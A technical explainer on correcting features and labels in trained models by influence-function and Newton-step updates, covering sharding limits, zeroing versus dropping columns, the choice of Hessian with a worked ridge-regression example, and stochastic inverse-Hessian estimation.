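# Unlearning features and labels with influence functions: the updates, their certified bounds, and where the bounds fail

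## Correcting a column or a set of labels in a trained model

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the effect of particular training data from a trained model. Most research on it concerns whole records, as when a person asks a company to erase their data and the company then has to deal with every model it trained on those data. In other cases the records can stay, and only one column of the table or some of the labels must change. For example, a bank might discover that its credit model took applicants' sex as an input, or a mail provider might discover that someone marked several hundred legitimate messages as spam.

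In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021) proposed what they describe as the first method for correcting features and labels in a trained model. They compute a single adjustment to the model's parameters from the old and corrected data, then add it without retraining. For one class of models, they also prove a bound on how far the result can be from a model trained from scratch. The final version of the paper appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2023.

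### Training and the retrained model

A supervised model learns from examples z = (x, y). Here x is a list of d numbers, the features, and y is the label, meaning the answer the model should give. The training set D is then a table with n rows, d feature columns and one column of labels. A feature column holds one input variable across all the rows, such as sex, or the number of times the word "invoice" occurs in each email. The model has p adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and training searches for the θ that makes the training loss small:

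L(θ; D) = ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Each term ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts one label. The last term, the regulariser, penalises large parameters, and the positive constant λ sets its strength. (Warnecke and colleagues add a random linear term bᵀθ, which is zero in ordinary training and matters only for their guarantee.)

The gradient of L is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter, and at a minimum all of them are zero. The Hessian is the p × p matrix of second derivatives. It measures curvature, that is, how fast the slope changes as θ moves in a given direction. If the curvature is at least some fixed μ > 0 in every direction and at every θ, the loss is strongly convex. Its minimum θ* then satisfies

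L(θ; D) ≥ L(θ*; D) + (μ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²

for every θ, so any other parameter vector has a strictly higher loss and the minimum is unique. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum θᵀx into a probability, is the standard example. The loss on a single row is convex but can be completely flat in some directions. The regulariser contributes curvature λ in all of them, and that makes the total strongly convex.

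Neural networks lack this property. Training one can produce many different parameter vectors, depending on the random starting point and the order of the training rows.

Researchers mostly judge unlearning against retraining, which means discarding the model, correcting the data and training from scratch. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Machine Unlearning*, call an unlearning procedure exact if its output has the same probability distribution as the retrained model's, and approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a set tolerance. If the loss is strongly convex and no randomness is added, retraining gives a single parameter vector, which is the target for unlearning. For a neural network, retraining gives a distribution of possible outcomes. Because the same data can produce networks with different parameters, comparing two sets of parameters shows little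 about whether unlearning succeeded.

Retraining meets the standard by definition, but Warnecke and colleagues give three reasons for wanting an alternative: training is expensive for large models, privacy law may forbid a company to keep the original data indefinitely, and a system that learns from a live stream may never have stored all of it. The second reason also counts slightly against their own method, which still needs the old and corrected versions of the rows that change, though not always the rest of the data.

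### Deleting rows, and why shards do not help with columns

Xu and colleagues state their definitions for deleting a set of samples, or rows. The best-known way of deleting rows exactly is sharding. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues split the training set at random into S disjoint shards and train a separate sub-model on each. The sub-models exchange nothing during training and make predictions by majority vote. Deleting a row requires retraining only the sub-model that learned from it. Bourtoule and colleagues also cut each shard into slices, feed these in one after another, and save the parameters before each new slice, so that retraining can restart from the last save before the deleted row was used.

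Sharding greatly reduces the retraining needed for a single deletion request. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (cleverhans, 2020), a plain-language account of the method, gives an example with a million rows split into ten shards, where deleting one row means retraining on 99,999 rows instead of 999,999. Slicing adds a further expected speedup of at most 1.5× for a single request.

The saving shrinks quickly as the number of affected rows grows. A given shard escapes one randomly placed change with probability 1 − 1/S, and it escapes K of them with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The expected share of the data that needs retraining is therefore 1 − (1 − 1/S)^K. (Bourtoule and colleagues also subtract the K deleted rows. A correction keeps those rows, so the subtraction falls away.) Warnecke and colleagues ask a different question, namely how likely it is that the changes hit every shard. Inclusion–exclusion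 gives the answer:

P(all S shards hit) = Σᵢ₌₀ˢ (−1)ⁱ C(S, i) (1 − i/S)^K

where C(S, i) is the number of ways to choose i shards out of S. With S = 20, the two formulas give these values:

| Changed points | Expected share of data to retrain | Chance that every shard is hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 14 | 51% | 0 |
| 60 | 95% | 36% |
| 150 | 99.95% | 99% |

Warnecke and colleagues cite the last row, where about 150 changed points are enough to reach all 20 shards, but sharding loses most of its benefit long before that. After 14 changes, half of the data needs retraining. After 60, often only one or two shards are untouched, which saves about a twentieth of the work. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly report a speed-up only while the number of requests stays below 3S, where S is the number of shards, which gives 60 requests for 20 shards. Neither formula depends on the size of the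 dataset, so these thresholds are the same for larger datasets. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous requests on several shards as a weakness of the method.

Using more shards can reduce accuracy. On simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than five percentage points with more than 20 shards, because each sub-model then learned from too little data. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the share of photographs for which the model's top five guesses included the correct answer fell by about 16 points under plain majority voting.

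They defend the method by arguing that deletion requests are rare, on the order of one per million records in the evidence they cite. That is a fair answer for rows but not for columns. When a model should never have used a column such as sex or age, the whole column needs correcting. Every row has a value in that column, so one decision by the bank changes thousands of rows at once and affects every shard.

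Bourtoule and colleagues grouped the rows most likely to be deleted into a few small shards, which reduced retraining but lowered accuracy by about one point. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) uses structured shards to remove a whole class from an image classifier. Grouping works when the affected rows are few enough to fit in a few shards. It could work for a rare word that occurs in 200 emails, if one knew in advance that the word would need correcting. It doesn't help with a column that has a value in every row, because every shard would contain affected rows.

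Apart from the computing time it takes, deleting every email that mentions a certain person discards what the filter learned about spam from the other words in those emails. Correcting only the cells that refer to that person keeps that information.

### Three operations

Warnecke and colleagues describe every correction by two sets. Z contains the changed points as they stood in the original data, and Z̃ contains the same points after correction. Swapping one set for the other turns D into the corrected data D′, and the training loss changes by exactly the terms that belong to those points:

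L(θ; D′) = L(θ; D) + Σ ℓ(z̃, θ) − Σ ℓ(z, θ)

The first sum runs over Z̃ and the second over Z. The retrained model is the exact minimum of this new loss. The method approximates that minimum with one step, computed from derivatives at the old parameters, instead of searching for it again. Leaving Z̃ empty gives the older problem of row deletion as a special case.

The three operations differ in how they build Z and Z̃.

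- **Replacing feature values.** Choose a set of rows Z and a set of features F. For each row (x, y) in Z, overwrite x[f] with a new value for every f in F, and leave the other features and the label alone. The new value may differ from row to row. One of the authors' examples is a credit card number that a random string of digits overwrites.
- **Replacing labels.** For each row (x, y) in Z, keep x and substitute a new label. It must come from the set of labels the model already knows: "spam" can become "legitimate", but not "uncertain" if the model has no such class.
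- **Revoking features.** Let Z contain every row of D in which at least one feature in F is non-zero. Set those features to zero, compute the update, and then physically remove the corresponding inputs from the model.

The paper's printed definitions are looser than this. They pair every feature in F with every value in a set V, which, taken literally, would produce several altered copies of each row. The proofs in the appendix match each original point with exactly one corrected point, and only that reading keeps the number of rows at n.

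Revocation needs its extra step because it changes the size of the model. A model with 81 inputs has more parameters than a model with 80, so adding a vector to the first cannot produce the second. Setting the column to zero keeps the size fixed during the update. This is valid only if training with a zeroed column gives the same model as training without the column.

### Lemma 1: zeroing a column and dropping it

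For models that take in their inputs through a linear expression θᵀx, Lemma 1 of the paper states that retraining on data without the columns F gives a model equivalent to one retrained with those columns set to zero.

To prove it, split the parameters into w, the weights on the columns in F, and u, all the others. On the zeroed data the weighted sum is

θᵀx = uᵀx₋F + wᵀ0 = uᵀx₋F

where x₋F is the row without those columns. This is precisely the sum that the smaller model computes. Every row therefore contributes the same loss in both cases, whatever w may be.

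The published proof goes straight from there to equal parameters. The regulariser deserves one more line. Since ‖θ‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖w‖², the loss on the zeroed data equals the loss of the smaller model at u, plus (λ/2)‖w‖². The two pieces share no variable, so each has its own minimum: u takes the value it would have in the smaller model, and w is zero. Strong convexity makes that solution unique. Deleting w then leaves exactly the smaller model. ∎

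The extra line shows why the final step of revocation removes the inputs. Without a regulariser, the loss is flat in the direction of w, so the Hessian has no inverse and w can take any value. With the random term bᵀθ, the minimum has w = −b_F/λ, where b_F is the part of b that belongs to the removed columns, and this is generally not zero. Either result would matter if the live system kept feeding real values into a column that its owner believed was no longer in use, and removing the inputs prevents this.

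The lemma extends only in part to a neural network whose first layer is fully connected. Each unit in that layer computes its own weighted sum of the inputs, so the two training problems still assign the same loss to matching parameters. But the last step of the proof needs a unique minimum, which such a network does not have, so two training runs can end at parameters that don't match.

Other models fall outside the lemma because a zero in their input is not the same as nothing:

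- A convolutional network slides one small set of weights across an image. Setting a pixel to zero typically paints it black, while dropping it would shift its neighbours.
- A model that looks up each category in a table of learned vectors treats 0 as an entry number, and entry 0 has a vector like any other.
- If the first step rescales each row by the mean and spread of its own features, a zero counts towards both and an absent feature counts towards neither.
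- If the model receives the cosine of a feature, as is common for the hour of the day, a zero arrives as 1.

The last of these is easy to fix by applying the operation to the transformed columns, which makes the model linear in its inputs again. Decision trees don't compute weighted sums, but a constant column usually doesn't affect them either, because there is nothing to split on. This makes no practical difference here, since trees have no gradient from which to compute an update.

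### Categories coded as zero

In a word-count column, zero has an obvious meaning: the word does not occur. In a column that codes women as 0 and men as 1, zero is a category. Revoking the whole column is still harmless, since every row ends up with the same value and Lemma 1 applies. (The coding does affect the size of Z. With codes 0 and 1 only the men count as changed points, with codes 1 and 2 everybody does, and the corrected data are identical either way.)

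Setting a feature to 0 in only some rows does not normally stop a model from using it. In tests on census data, Warnecke and colleagues set the marital status, sex and race of randomly selected people to 0 to simulate the removal of discriminatory bias. If sex is coded as 0 for women and 1 for men, this records the selected men as women and leaves the selected women unchanged. The sex column becomes noisier, but a model retrained on it would normally still give it some weight. The test can measure how closely an update matches retraining, which was its main purpose, but it cannot produce a model that ignores sex, because the retrained model does not ignore it either. Giving each category its own 0/1 column avoids the false entries, but setting all the marital status columns to 0 then describes a person with no marital status, a pattern that will not occur when the model is used.

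In one real medical case, "blank" coincides with "category 0". Doctors estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, and until recently the standard US equation also included a coefficient for Black patients. Some hospitals removed race by leaving out that coefficient, which gives every Black patient the value for a non-Black patient. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared this shortcut with refitting the regression without the race column, and checked both against directly measured filtration in 4,050 people. The errors below are medians, in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface.

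| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Race coefficient left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The refit changed all the other coefficients, which the shortcut left unchanged. In unlearning terms, the refitted equation is the retrained model. Lemma 1 equates dropping the column with zeroing it *before training*, which does not justify zeroing a column when the model is used and keeping the old parameters. Retraining without a column also does not make errors equal across groups. The gap between the two groups was 7.6 units under both race-free equations, against 3.2 under the original, and the refit only spread it over everyone. A joint task force of two US kidney organisations still recommended the refitted equation for all laboratories in the country,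 according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, after weighing consequences for care and patient-centredness as well as accuracy.

### Text, and facts spread over many columns

In a language model that predicts text one character at a time, each character is both the label of one training example and a feature in the examples for the characters that follow. Warnecke and colleagues planted a sentence containing a telephone number in the text of *Alice in Wonderland* and then set out to correct a model trained on that text. They change both labels and features in a single set of corrected points, because changing only the labels would leave the digits as context for later characters, and changing only the features would still train the model to produce digits after "My telephone number is".

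Revocation has no counterpart in a model that predicts the next character of a text. A column there means something like "the third character before the one to predict", and the telephone number passes through all of these positions as the text moves along. Text also has no natural zero, so somebody has to choose a replacement of the same length. For a five-digit number, one of the paper's replacements was the word "taken". The model is then retrained on a book in which Alice's telephone number is "taken", and a different replacement would give a different retrained model. The corrected text therefore depends partly on the preferences of the person making the correction, whereas the corrected data for a sex column follow from the request.

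Personal information in a table can be just as scattered. For a spam filter with 4,902 word columns, the authors revoked columns that correspond to personal names. The set F can contain any number of columns, so the definition copes with a person who appears under a first name, a surname and a nickname, as long as someone lists all three. But revocation is blunt. Removing the column for "rose" affects the person, the flower and the verb in every email. Replacing the value only in emails about the person is more precise, and it requires a list of those emails as well. (Even a complete list leaves open whether other columns are proxies, from which the model can partly infer the removed one.)

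All three operations start from such a list, which the method does not supply. Warnecke and colleagues state that they repair leaks and do not look for them. Some lists are much harder to compile than others. Revoking sex as a feature requires the name of a column. Undoing mislabelling requires knowing which labels are wrong and what each should have been. Removing a home address that thousands of posts have repeated requires finding every copy, including abbreviations and misspellings. Any copy the search misses stays in the corrected data, so even an update that perfectly matched retraining on those data would leave that copy's influence in the model.

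## How the first-order and second-order updates are computed

Given the changed points and their corrected versions, the update needs only derivatives of the loss at the trained parameters θ*. To derive the update, one gradually shifts weight from the original points to the corrected ones and asks how the best parameters change in response.

### Shifting weight from old points to new ones

Let ε run from 0 to 1. Give every original point in Z the weight 1 − ε and every corrected point in Z̃ the weight ε, so that the training loss becomes

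L_ε(θ) = L(θ; D) + ε [Σ ℓ(z̃, θ) − Σ ℓ(z, θ)]

At ε = 0 this is the original loss, with its minimum at θ*. At ε = 1 it is the loss on the corrected data, with its minimum at the retrained model. As ε increases from 0 to 1, the minimum traces a path θ_ε. Retraining finds the end of that path, while the update estimates it from the shape of the loss at the start.

The guess uses two differences, both taken at θ*:

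G = Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, θ*) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

C = Σ ∇²ℓ(z̃, θ*) − Σ ∇²ℓ(z, θ*)

G is the gradient of the loss on the corrected points minus its gradient on the original points, and C is the same difference for second derivatives. If H is the Hessian of the original training loss at θ*, then H + C is the Hessian of the loss on the corrected data at θ*.

Since θ_ε minimises L_ε, the gradient there is zero:

0 = ∇L(θ_ε; D) + ε [Σ ∇ℓ(z̃, θ_ε) − Σ ∇ℓ(z, θ_ε)]

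For most models this equation has no closed-form solution. But θ_ε stays close to θ* while ε is small, which allows a first-order Taylor expansion around θ*:

0 ≈ ∇L(θ*; D) + εG + (H + εC)(θ_ε − θ*)

The first term is zero because θ* minimises the original loss. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε (H + εC)⁻¹ G

From here one can finish in two ways. One can divide by ε and let ε go to zero, in which case C disappears and what remains is the direction in which the path sets out, −H⁻¹G. That derivative is the influence function. Following it in a straight line all the way to ε = 1 gives

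θ_new = θ* − H⁻¹G  (original-data Hessian)

Or one can keep C and set ε = 1 directly:

θ_new = θ* − (H + C)⁻¹G  (Newton step)

Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a quadratic to it at the current point and moving to the quadratic's minimum, a step equal to minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient. The second formula applies this step to the loss on the corrected data, starting from θ*. The corrected loss differs from the original only in the terms for the changed points, and the original loss has zero gradient at θ*, so the gradient of the corrected loss at θ* is G.

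Warnecke and colleagues derive the version without C and call it the second-order update. Either version needs an invertible Hessian, which a strongly convex loss guarantees.

### From regression diagnostics to unlearning

Statisticians developed influence functions to measure how much a fitted model depends on single observations. Warnecke and colleagues credit Cook and Weisberg, whose work from the early 1980s dealt with linear regression, although related ideas such as the infinitesimal jackknife date from the early 1970s. The datasets were tiny by present standards, and one of Cook and Weisberg's had 24 observations and 10 parameters.

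The technique reached a wide machine-learning audience through Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, who wanted to trace a model's predictions back to the training examples responsible for them. One of their derivations already covers the operation needed here, for a single point: they move a little weight from z = (x, y) to an altered point (x + δ, y), obtain −H⁻¹ times the difference in gradients, and note that the same works for a change in y. (They divide the training loss by n, so replacing a point completely means ε = 1/n in their notation and ε = 1 in the one above. The parameters change by the same amount.)

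Koh and Liang also point out that δ does not have to be small. Only the weight has to change by small amounts, so the method can handle discrete changes, such as flipping a label or a value in a sex column coded 0 and 1.

Warnecke and colleagues sum this expression over whole sets of points and add the result to the parameters. The approximation needs to be more accurate here than when it is used for explanation, because people will use the updated model. Koh and Liang tested their estimates by removing single images from a set of 55,000 handwritten digits, and for logistic regression the predicted changes in loss closely matched those from retraining. The method relies on the model changing little, so they left larger changes, which would include correcting a column in every row, as an open question.

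### The first-order update and its rate

Without second derivatives, the loss on the corrected data looks like a tilted plane:

L(θ* + Δ; D′) ≈ L(θ*; D′) + GᵀΔ

For a step of fixed length, the loss falls fastest when Δ points directly away from G. A plane has no lowest point, though, so the expansion supplies a direction and no distance. Somebody has to choose the distance, and this is the unlearning rate τ:

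θ_new = θ* − τG

Warnecke and colleagues contrast this with gradient descent on the corrected points alone, which would teach the model the new values without cancelling the old ones. That contrast is fair, but the first-order update is itself an ordinary gradient step, because G is the gradient of the whole corrected-data loss at θ*. The unchanged rows drop out of the formula because their gradients, together with the regulariser's, exactly balance those of the original changed points. A full step on n rows therefore costs only 2|Z| gradients. (The balance holds only if training reached the minimum. If it stopped early, some gradient is left over, and the formula ignores it.)

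The first-order update uses τ in place of the inverse Hessian, which amounts to assuming that the loss has curvature 1/τ in every direction. If the loss is quadratic and has curvature h along a principal direction of its Hessian, the step covers a fraction τh of the distance to the retrained model in that direction. When τh is well below 1, the step leaves most of the correction undone. When τh is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots but the model still ends up closer than it began, and above 2 it ends up farther away. The direction with the highest curvature therefore limits τ, and the step makes little of the correction in directions with much lower curvature. For example, if the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, setting τ to 1/100 completes the correction in the first direction but only 1% of it in the second.

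The derivation does not give a value for τ, so Warnecke and colleagues calibrate it against a measure of success. For their language model, this was how likely the model still was to produce the planted telephone number. In an image-classification test, they used τ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ for batches of 512 corrected labels. This calibration requires a test for the unwanted information, which is less obvious for the influence of a sex column on thousands of credit scores than for a planted telephone number. For a convex model, the owner can instead choose the τ that gives the smallest gradient on the corrected data after the step, but checking each candidate requires a pass over all rows.

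### Which data the Hessian comes from

The second-order update has no rate to choose, but it requires choosing which dataset to compute the Hessian on, and Warnecke and colleagues are inconsistent about this. Their derivation drops C, so the Hessian is computed on the original data D. Their proof of the error bound subtracts one Hessian from another row by row over the corrected data D′, which makes sense only if the inverted Hessian is also computed on D′. Their pseudocode draws its batches from D′, while the text beside it draws them from D. The difference is easy to miss because their symbol for the Hessian includes the parameters but not the dataset.

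Their proof builds on *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020), which is clearer about which Hessian it uses. That method deletes rows from linear models and defines the Hessian on the remaining rows, so its update is a Newton step. However, Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, write out the same method with the Hessian of the full original data.

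When one row out of 50,000 disappears, C is usually tiny and the slip is harmless. A small ridge regression shows what can happen when a column disappears. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

L(θ) = ½‖Xθ − y‖² + ½λ‖θ‖²

Take two feature columns, each with squared length 100, whose inner product is 90. They are therefore strongly correlated. Let λ = 1, and let y be a copy of feature 2. The Hessian is XᵀX + λI, with rows (101, 90) and (90, 101), and Xᵀy = (90, 100). Setting the gradient to zero gives the trained weights

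θ* = (90/2101, 2000/2101) ≈ (0.043, 0.952)

The model relies almost entirely on feature 2. Suppose we must remove it. Retraining on feature 1 alone gives that feature a weight of 90/101 ≈ 0.891, because it is a good substitute for feature 2.

To imitate this with an update, set feature 2 to zero. The corrected Hessian is diagonal, with entries 101 and 1, and the gradient difference is

G = (101 × 0.043 − 90, 0.952) ≈ (−85.67, 0.952)

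The Newton step divides each entry of G by the matching diagonal entry. The first weight becomes 0.043 + 85.67/101 = 0.891 and the second becomes 0.952 − 0.952 = 0, exactly as in the retrained model.

With the original-data Hessian, the step is

−H⁻¹G = (1/2101) × (101 × 85.67 + 90 × 0.952, −90 × 85.67 − 101 × 0.952) ≈ (4.16, −3.72)

and the new weights are 4.20 and −2.76. Revocation then deletes the second input, and 4.20 is left standing alone.

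| Model after removing feature 2 | Weight on feature 1 | Loss on corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| No update, input simply dropped | 0.043 | 46.2 |
| Update with original-data Hessian | 4.20 | 564 |
| Newton step | 0.891 | 9.9 |
| Retrained | 0.891 | 9.9 |

The update with the wrong Hessian moves the weight in the right direction but almost five times too far, so it is much worse than no update.

This happens because the columns are correlated. In the original data, raising one weight and lowering the other hardly changes the predictions, because the two columns nearly cancel. The original Hessian therefore has a low curvature of 11 in that direction, against 191 when both weights rise together. A large move in a low-curvature direction adds little to the loss, so the update makes one. Once feature 2 is zero, nothing cancels the rise in the first weight, and the true curvature for that weight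 is 101.

The same failure appears along the path θ_ε, which starts steeply and then flattens, so a straight line from the start overshoots it. At ε = 0.1 the exact weight on feature 1 is 0.342, and the line predicts 0.459. Halfway along the path, the exact weight is 0.749 and the prediction is 2.12.

The correlation in this example is extreme, but a weaker one still causes an error. If the inner product is 50 instead of 90, the original-data Hessian gives a first weight of 0.660, while retraining gives 0.495. With uncorrelated columns, the two Hessians agree on the first weight. The error is largest when the remaining data contain a good proxy for the removed column, as they often do when people remove sex or race from a model.

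### Deleted rows, changed labels and changed columns

Most evidence on the choice of Hessian comes from row deletion. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) trained logistic regressions on five two-class tasks with images, emails and sound recordings, then deleted between 0.1% and 5% of the training rows and compared the predicted effects with those of retraining. The Newton step's predictions were close to the actual effects throughout, while influence functions typically underestimated them. One dataset had only 4,137 emails for 3,294 word columns. In further tests, influence functions did well when rows greatly outnumbered parameters or when the regulariser was strong, since in both cases deleting a few rows barely changes the Hessian.

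When rows are deleted from a convex model, an update that uses the original Hessian takes too short a step, as measured in the Hessian norm. Each row adds curvature or leaves it unchanged, so deleting rows can only lower the curvature, which makes the original Hessian too large and its inverse too small. Zeroing a column can raise the curvature in some directions and lower it in others. In the ridge example, the curvature for raising one weight and lowering the other increases from 11 to 51, the curvature for raising both falls from 191 to 51, and the update is far too large.

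When rows are deleted, how much the choice of update matters depends on the number of deleted rows k and the number of features d. For logistic regression on normally distributed features, with rows deleted at random from a total of n, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) proved in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the Newton step differs from the retrained model by about kd/n² and from the influence-function estimate by about (k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n², both up to logarithmic factors. The second gap is √(k/d) + √(d/k) times the first, so with a hundred times as many features as deleted rows, the influence function is roughly ten times less accurate. Their proof assumes that k is far below √n. A column correction can change all n rows, so these rates do not carry over, but the mechanism behind them does.

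Label corrections are a much easier case. In least squares, the Hessian XᵀX + λI does not contain y at all. In logistic regression, each row contributes

σ(θᵀx) (1 − σ(θᵀx)) xxᵀ

where σ turns the weighted sum into a probability, and the label is absent there too. Correcting labels leaves C = 0 in both models, so the original-data Hessian and the corrected-data Hessian are the same matrix and the two updates coincide. The inconsistency in the paper by Warnecke and colleagues therefore matters for features and not for labels, at least in linear models.

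Revoking a column from a linear model also allows a shortcut that keeps the original Hessian and still gets the ridge example right. Training without column j is the same as training on the original data with the weight θ_j held at zero, because a column with zero weight contributes nothing to the predictions. Minimising a quadratic loss under that restriction gives

θ_new = θ* − [θ*_j / (H⁻¹)_jj] × (column j of H⁻¹)

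For the example, this is 0.043 + 0.952 × 90/101 = 0.891. The original Hessian is thus usable for finding where the minimum lies when one weight is zero, but not for finding it from how the minimum begins to move as the column is scaled down. The same formula underlies Optimal Brain Surgeon, an early 1990s method for pruning neural network weights. The formula works for removing entire columns, but not for replacing selected values within one.

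### When one step is exact

The Newton step gave the exact retrained weight because the loss was quadratic. A quadratic has the same Hessian everywhere, so the Taylor expansion at the start of the derivation has no remainder. Guo and colleagues conclude that for least squares, the gradient residual is exactly zero after the update, so the model needs no added noise to hide it.

A Newton step is not exact for logistic regression, because the Hessian depends on the current probabilities, through the factor σ(1 − σ), as well as on the features. The step uses the corrected features but the old probabilities, and the error comes from the change in those probabilities as the parameters move. The Hessian of the original data uses the old values of both. For small changes the error of the Newton step is slight. In 1981, Daryl Pregibon noticed that a single Newton step was remarkably accurate for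 removing one observation from a logistic regression. Certified unlearning is based on a formal bound on this error.

For larger moves, one can take more steps. Guo and Cao argue that a single Newton step becomes unreliable when deletions are concentrated in one group of people or one class, because the remaining data then follow a different distribution. They repeat the step with a cap on its length, and accept a step only if the loss falls by a large enough fraction of the decrease predicted by the quadratic approximation. They study row deletion, but zeroing a column changes the input distribution by design, so it resembles concentrated deletion more than random deletion. Each additional step requires a new gradient and Hessian, which adds computation.

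### Inverting the Hessian directly

With n rows and p parameters, forming the Hessian takes on the order of np² operations, inverting it takes p³, and storing it takes p² numbers. For a linear model with a few thousand features this is feasible, but it does not always beat retraining. Warnecke and colleagues measured average runtimes for logistic regression on four datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Retraining | Second-order update |
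|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 6.71 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Census | 81 | 2.94 s | 0.03 s |
| Android malware | 2,081 | 6.82 s | 0.63 s |
| Spam | 4,902 | 1.52 s | 5.42 s |

The second-order update took more than three times as long as training from scratch on the spam data. For the malware data, the paper reports a speed-up of 4×, but its runtimes give about 11×. The first-order update doesn't need the Hessian matrix and was faster than retraining on each of the four datasets, by a factor of 38 on the spam data and about 600 on the census data.

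Most of the second-order update's runtime goes to the inversion, which took about 90% of it on the malware data. Computing the inverse in advance reduces each later correction to one matrix–vector product. Warnecke and colleagues mention this option for models that receive repeated requests, but warn that it reduces accuracy. The precomputed inverse has to be that of the original data, because nobody knows the corrected data until the request arrives. The fastest version of the update is therefore the one that produced 4.20 in the ridge example. For whole columns in a linear model, the restricted formula above avoids this loss of accuracy, as it takes everything it needs from the stored inverse.

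### Computing the product without the matrix

Inverting the Hessian H directly is impractical for a neural network. The language model of Warnecke and colleagues has 3.3 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 11 trillion entries and would fill roughly 44 terabytes at four bytes each. But the update needs only the vector u = H⁻¹G, which can be found using only products Hv of the Hessian with a vector v.

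Such a product is cheap because

Hv = ∇(vᵀ∇L(θ))

for any fixed vector v. One computes the gradient, takes its inner product with v to get a single number, and differentiates that number again. This Hessian–vector product costs about as much as a gradient, and the full matrix never appears.

The classical method for computing u is conjugate gradients, which minimizes ½uᵀHu − Gᵀu step by step. In exact arithmetic it reaches the minimum in at most p steps. In practice a good approximation takes far fewer, but every step passes over all n rows.

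For large datasets, Koh and Liang turned to a cheaper estimate from Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*. It rests on the geometric series. For a number h between 0 and 2,

1/h = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …

and the same holds for a matrix H whose eigenvalues, its curvatures along the principal directions, all lie in that range. Multiplying the series by G and writing it as a recursion gives

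u₀ = G,  u_j = G + (I − H) u_{j−1}

Each round adds one term of the series and needs one Hessian–vector product. Agarwal and colleagues replace H in each round with an estimate from a random row or a small batch, so the computation per round no longer depends on n. In Koh and Liang's test on 55,000 digits, ten runs of 5,000 single-row rounds gave accurate results with 50,000 products, fewer than one per row.

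Warnecke and colleagues require every eigenvalue of the matrix to be smaller than 1 in absolute value for convergence. This condition is not sufficient, because an eigenvalue of −0.1 gives a factor of 1.1, whose powers grow with every round. Agarwal and colleagues also require the matrix to be positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero.

### Scaling and damping

Real Hessians often violate this condition in both directions. Their largest eigenvalues are far above 2, and for neural networks some are zero or negative. The usual remedy is to divide the Hessian by a scale s and add a small damping d to its diagonal:

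u ← G + (1 − d)u − Hu/s

When this recursion settles, u no longer changes, so (H/s + dI)u = G. Rearranged, this is

u = s (H + sd·I)⁻¹ G

The result is s times too large, so one has to divide it by s at the end. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the same limit in different notation. The pseudocode printed by Warnecke and colleagues omits both this division and the minus sign of the second-order update, so code that follows it literally will take a step s times too large in the wrong direction. In their image test s was 2 × 10⁵, and the corrected networks worked well, so the code they ran presumably includes both.

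The rearranged formula also shows that the damping added to the original Hessian is sd, not d. In the same image test, d was 10⁻⁴ but sd was 20. In a direction with curvature h, damping of this size shortens a Newton step to h/(h + 20) of its proper length, so the step barely changes where h is much larger than 20 and almost vanishes where h is much smaller. A damped update is therefore not exact even for least squares. In the ridge example, adding 20 to the corrected Hessian would stop the weight on feature 1 at 0.751 instead of 0.891.

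### How many rounds, and how large a batch

Each round multiplies the remaining error in a given direction by 1 − h, where h is the scaled and damped curvature in that direction. The error therefore shrinks most slowly in the flattest direction, which determines the number of rounds needed. Agarwal and colleagues prove their guarantee for at least 2κ ln(4κ) rounds, where κ is the condition number, roughly the largest curvature divided by the smallest.

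Zeroing a column makes this number large, but the slow convergence does no harm, because revocation discards the weight on that column afterwards and the corrected Hessian no longer links it to the other weights. In a linear model, the weight on a zeroed column has only the regulariser's curvature λ, which is usually the smallest there is. In the ridge example with s = 101 and no damping, that weight needs 463 terms of the series to come within 1% of its target, while the weight on feature 1 is correct from the first term.

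Random batches add further error. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) analyse the recursion as stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic ½uᵀHu − Gᵀu. With a suitable scale, the average over many runs converges to the right answer, but a single run may not converge if its batches are too small. They derive a minimum batch size proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of H divided by the largest one, and show that extra rounds do not remove the remaining sampling error.

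The requirements are moderate for the networks they examined. With damping of 5, they recommend batches of at least 100 images and 150 rounds for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters. For Mistral, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they recommend batches of at least 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 2,000 rounds. Both recommendations apply to a substitute for the Hessian that has no negative eigenvalues.

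*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) proposes speeding up the recursion by preconditioning, or multiplying each step by a rough inverse of the curvature so that flat and steep directions converge at more similar rates. The rough inverse has to be computed only once per model.

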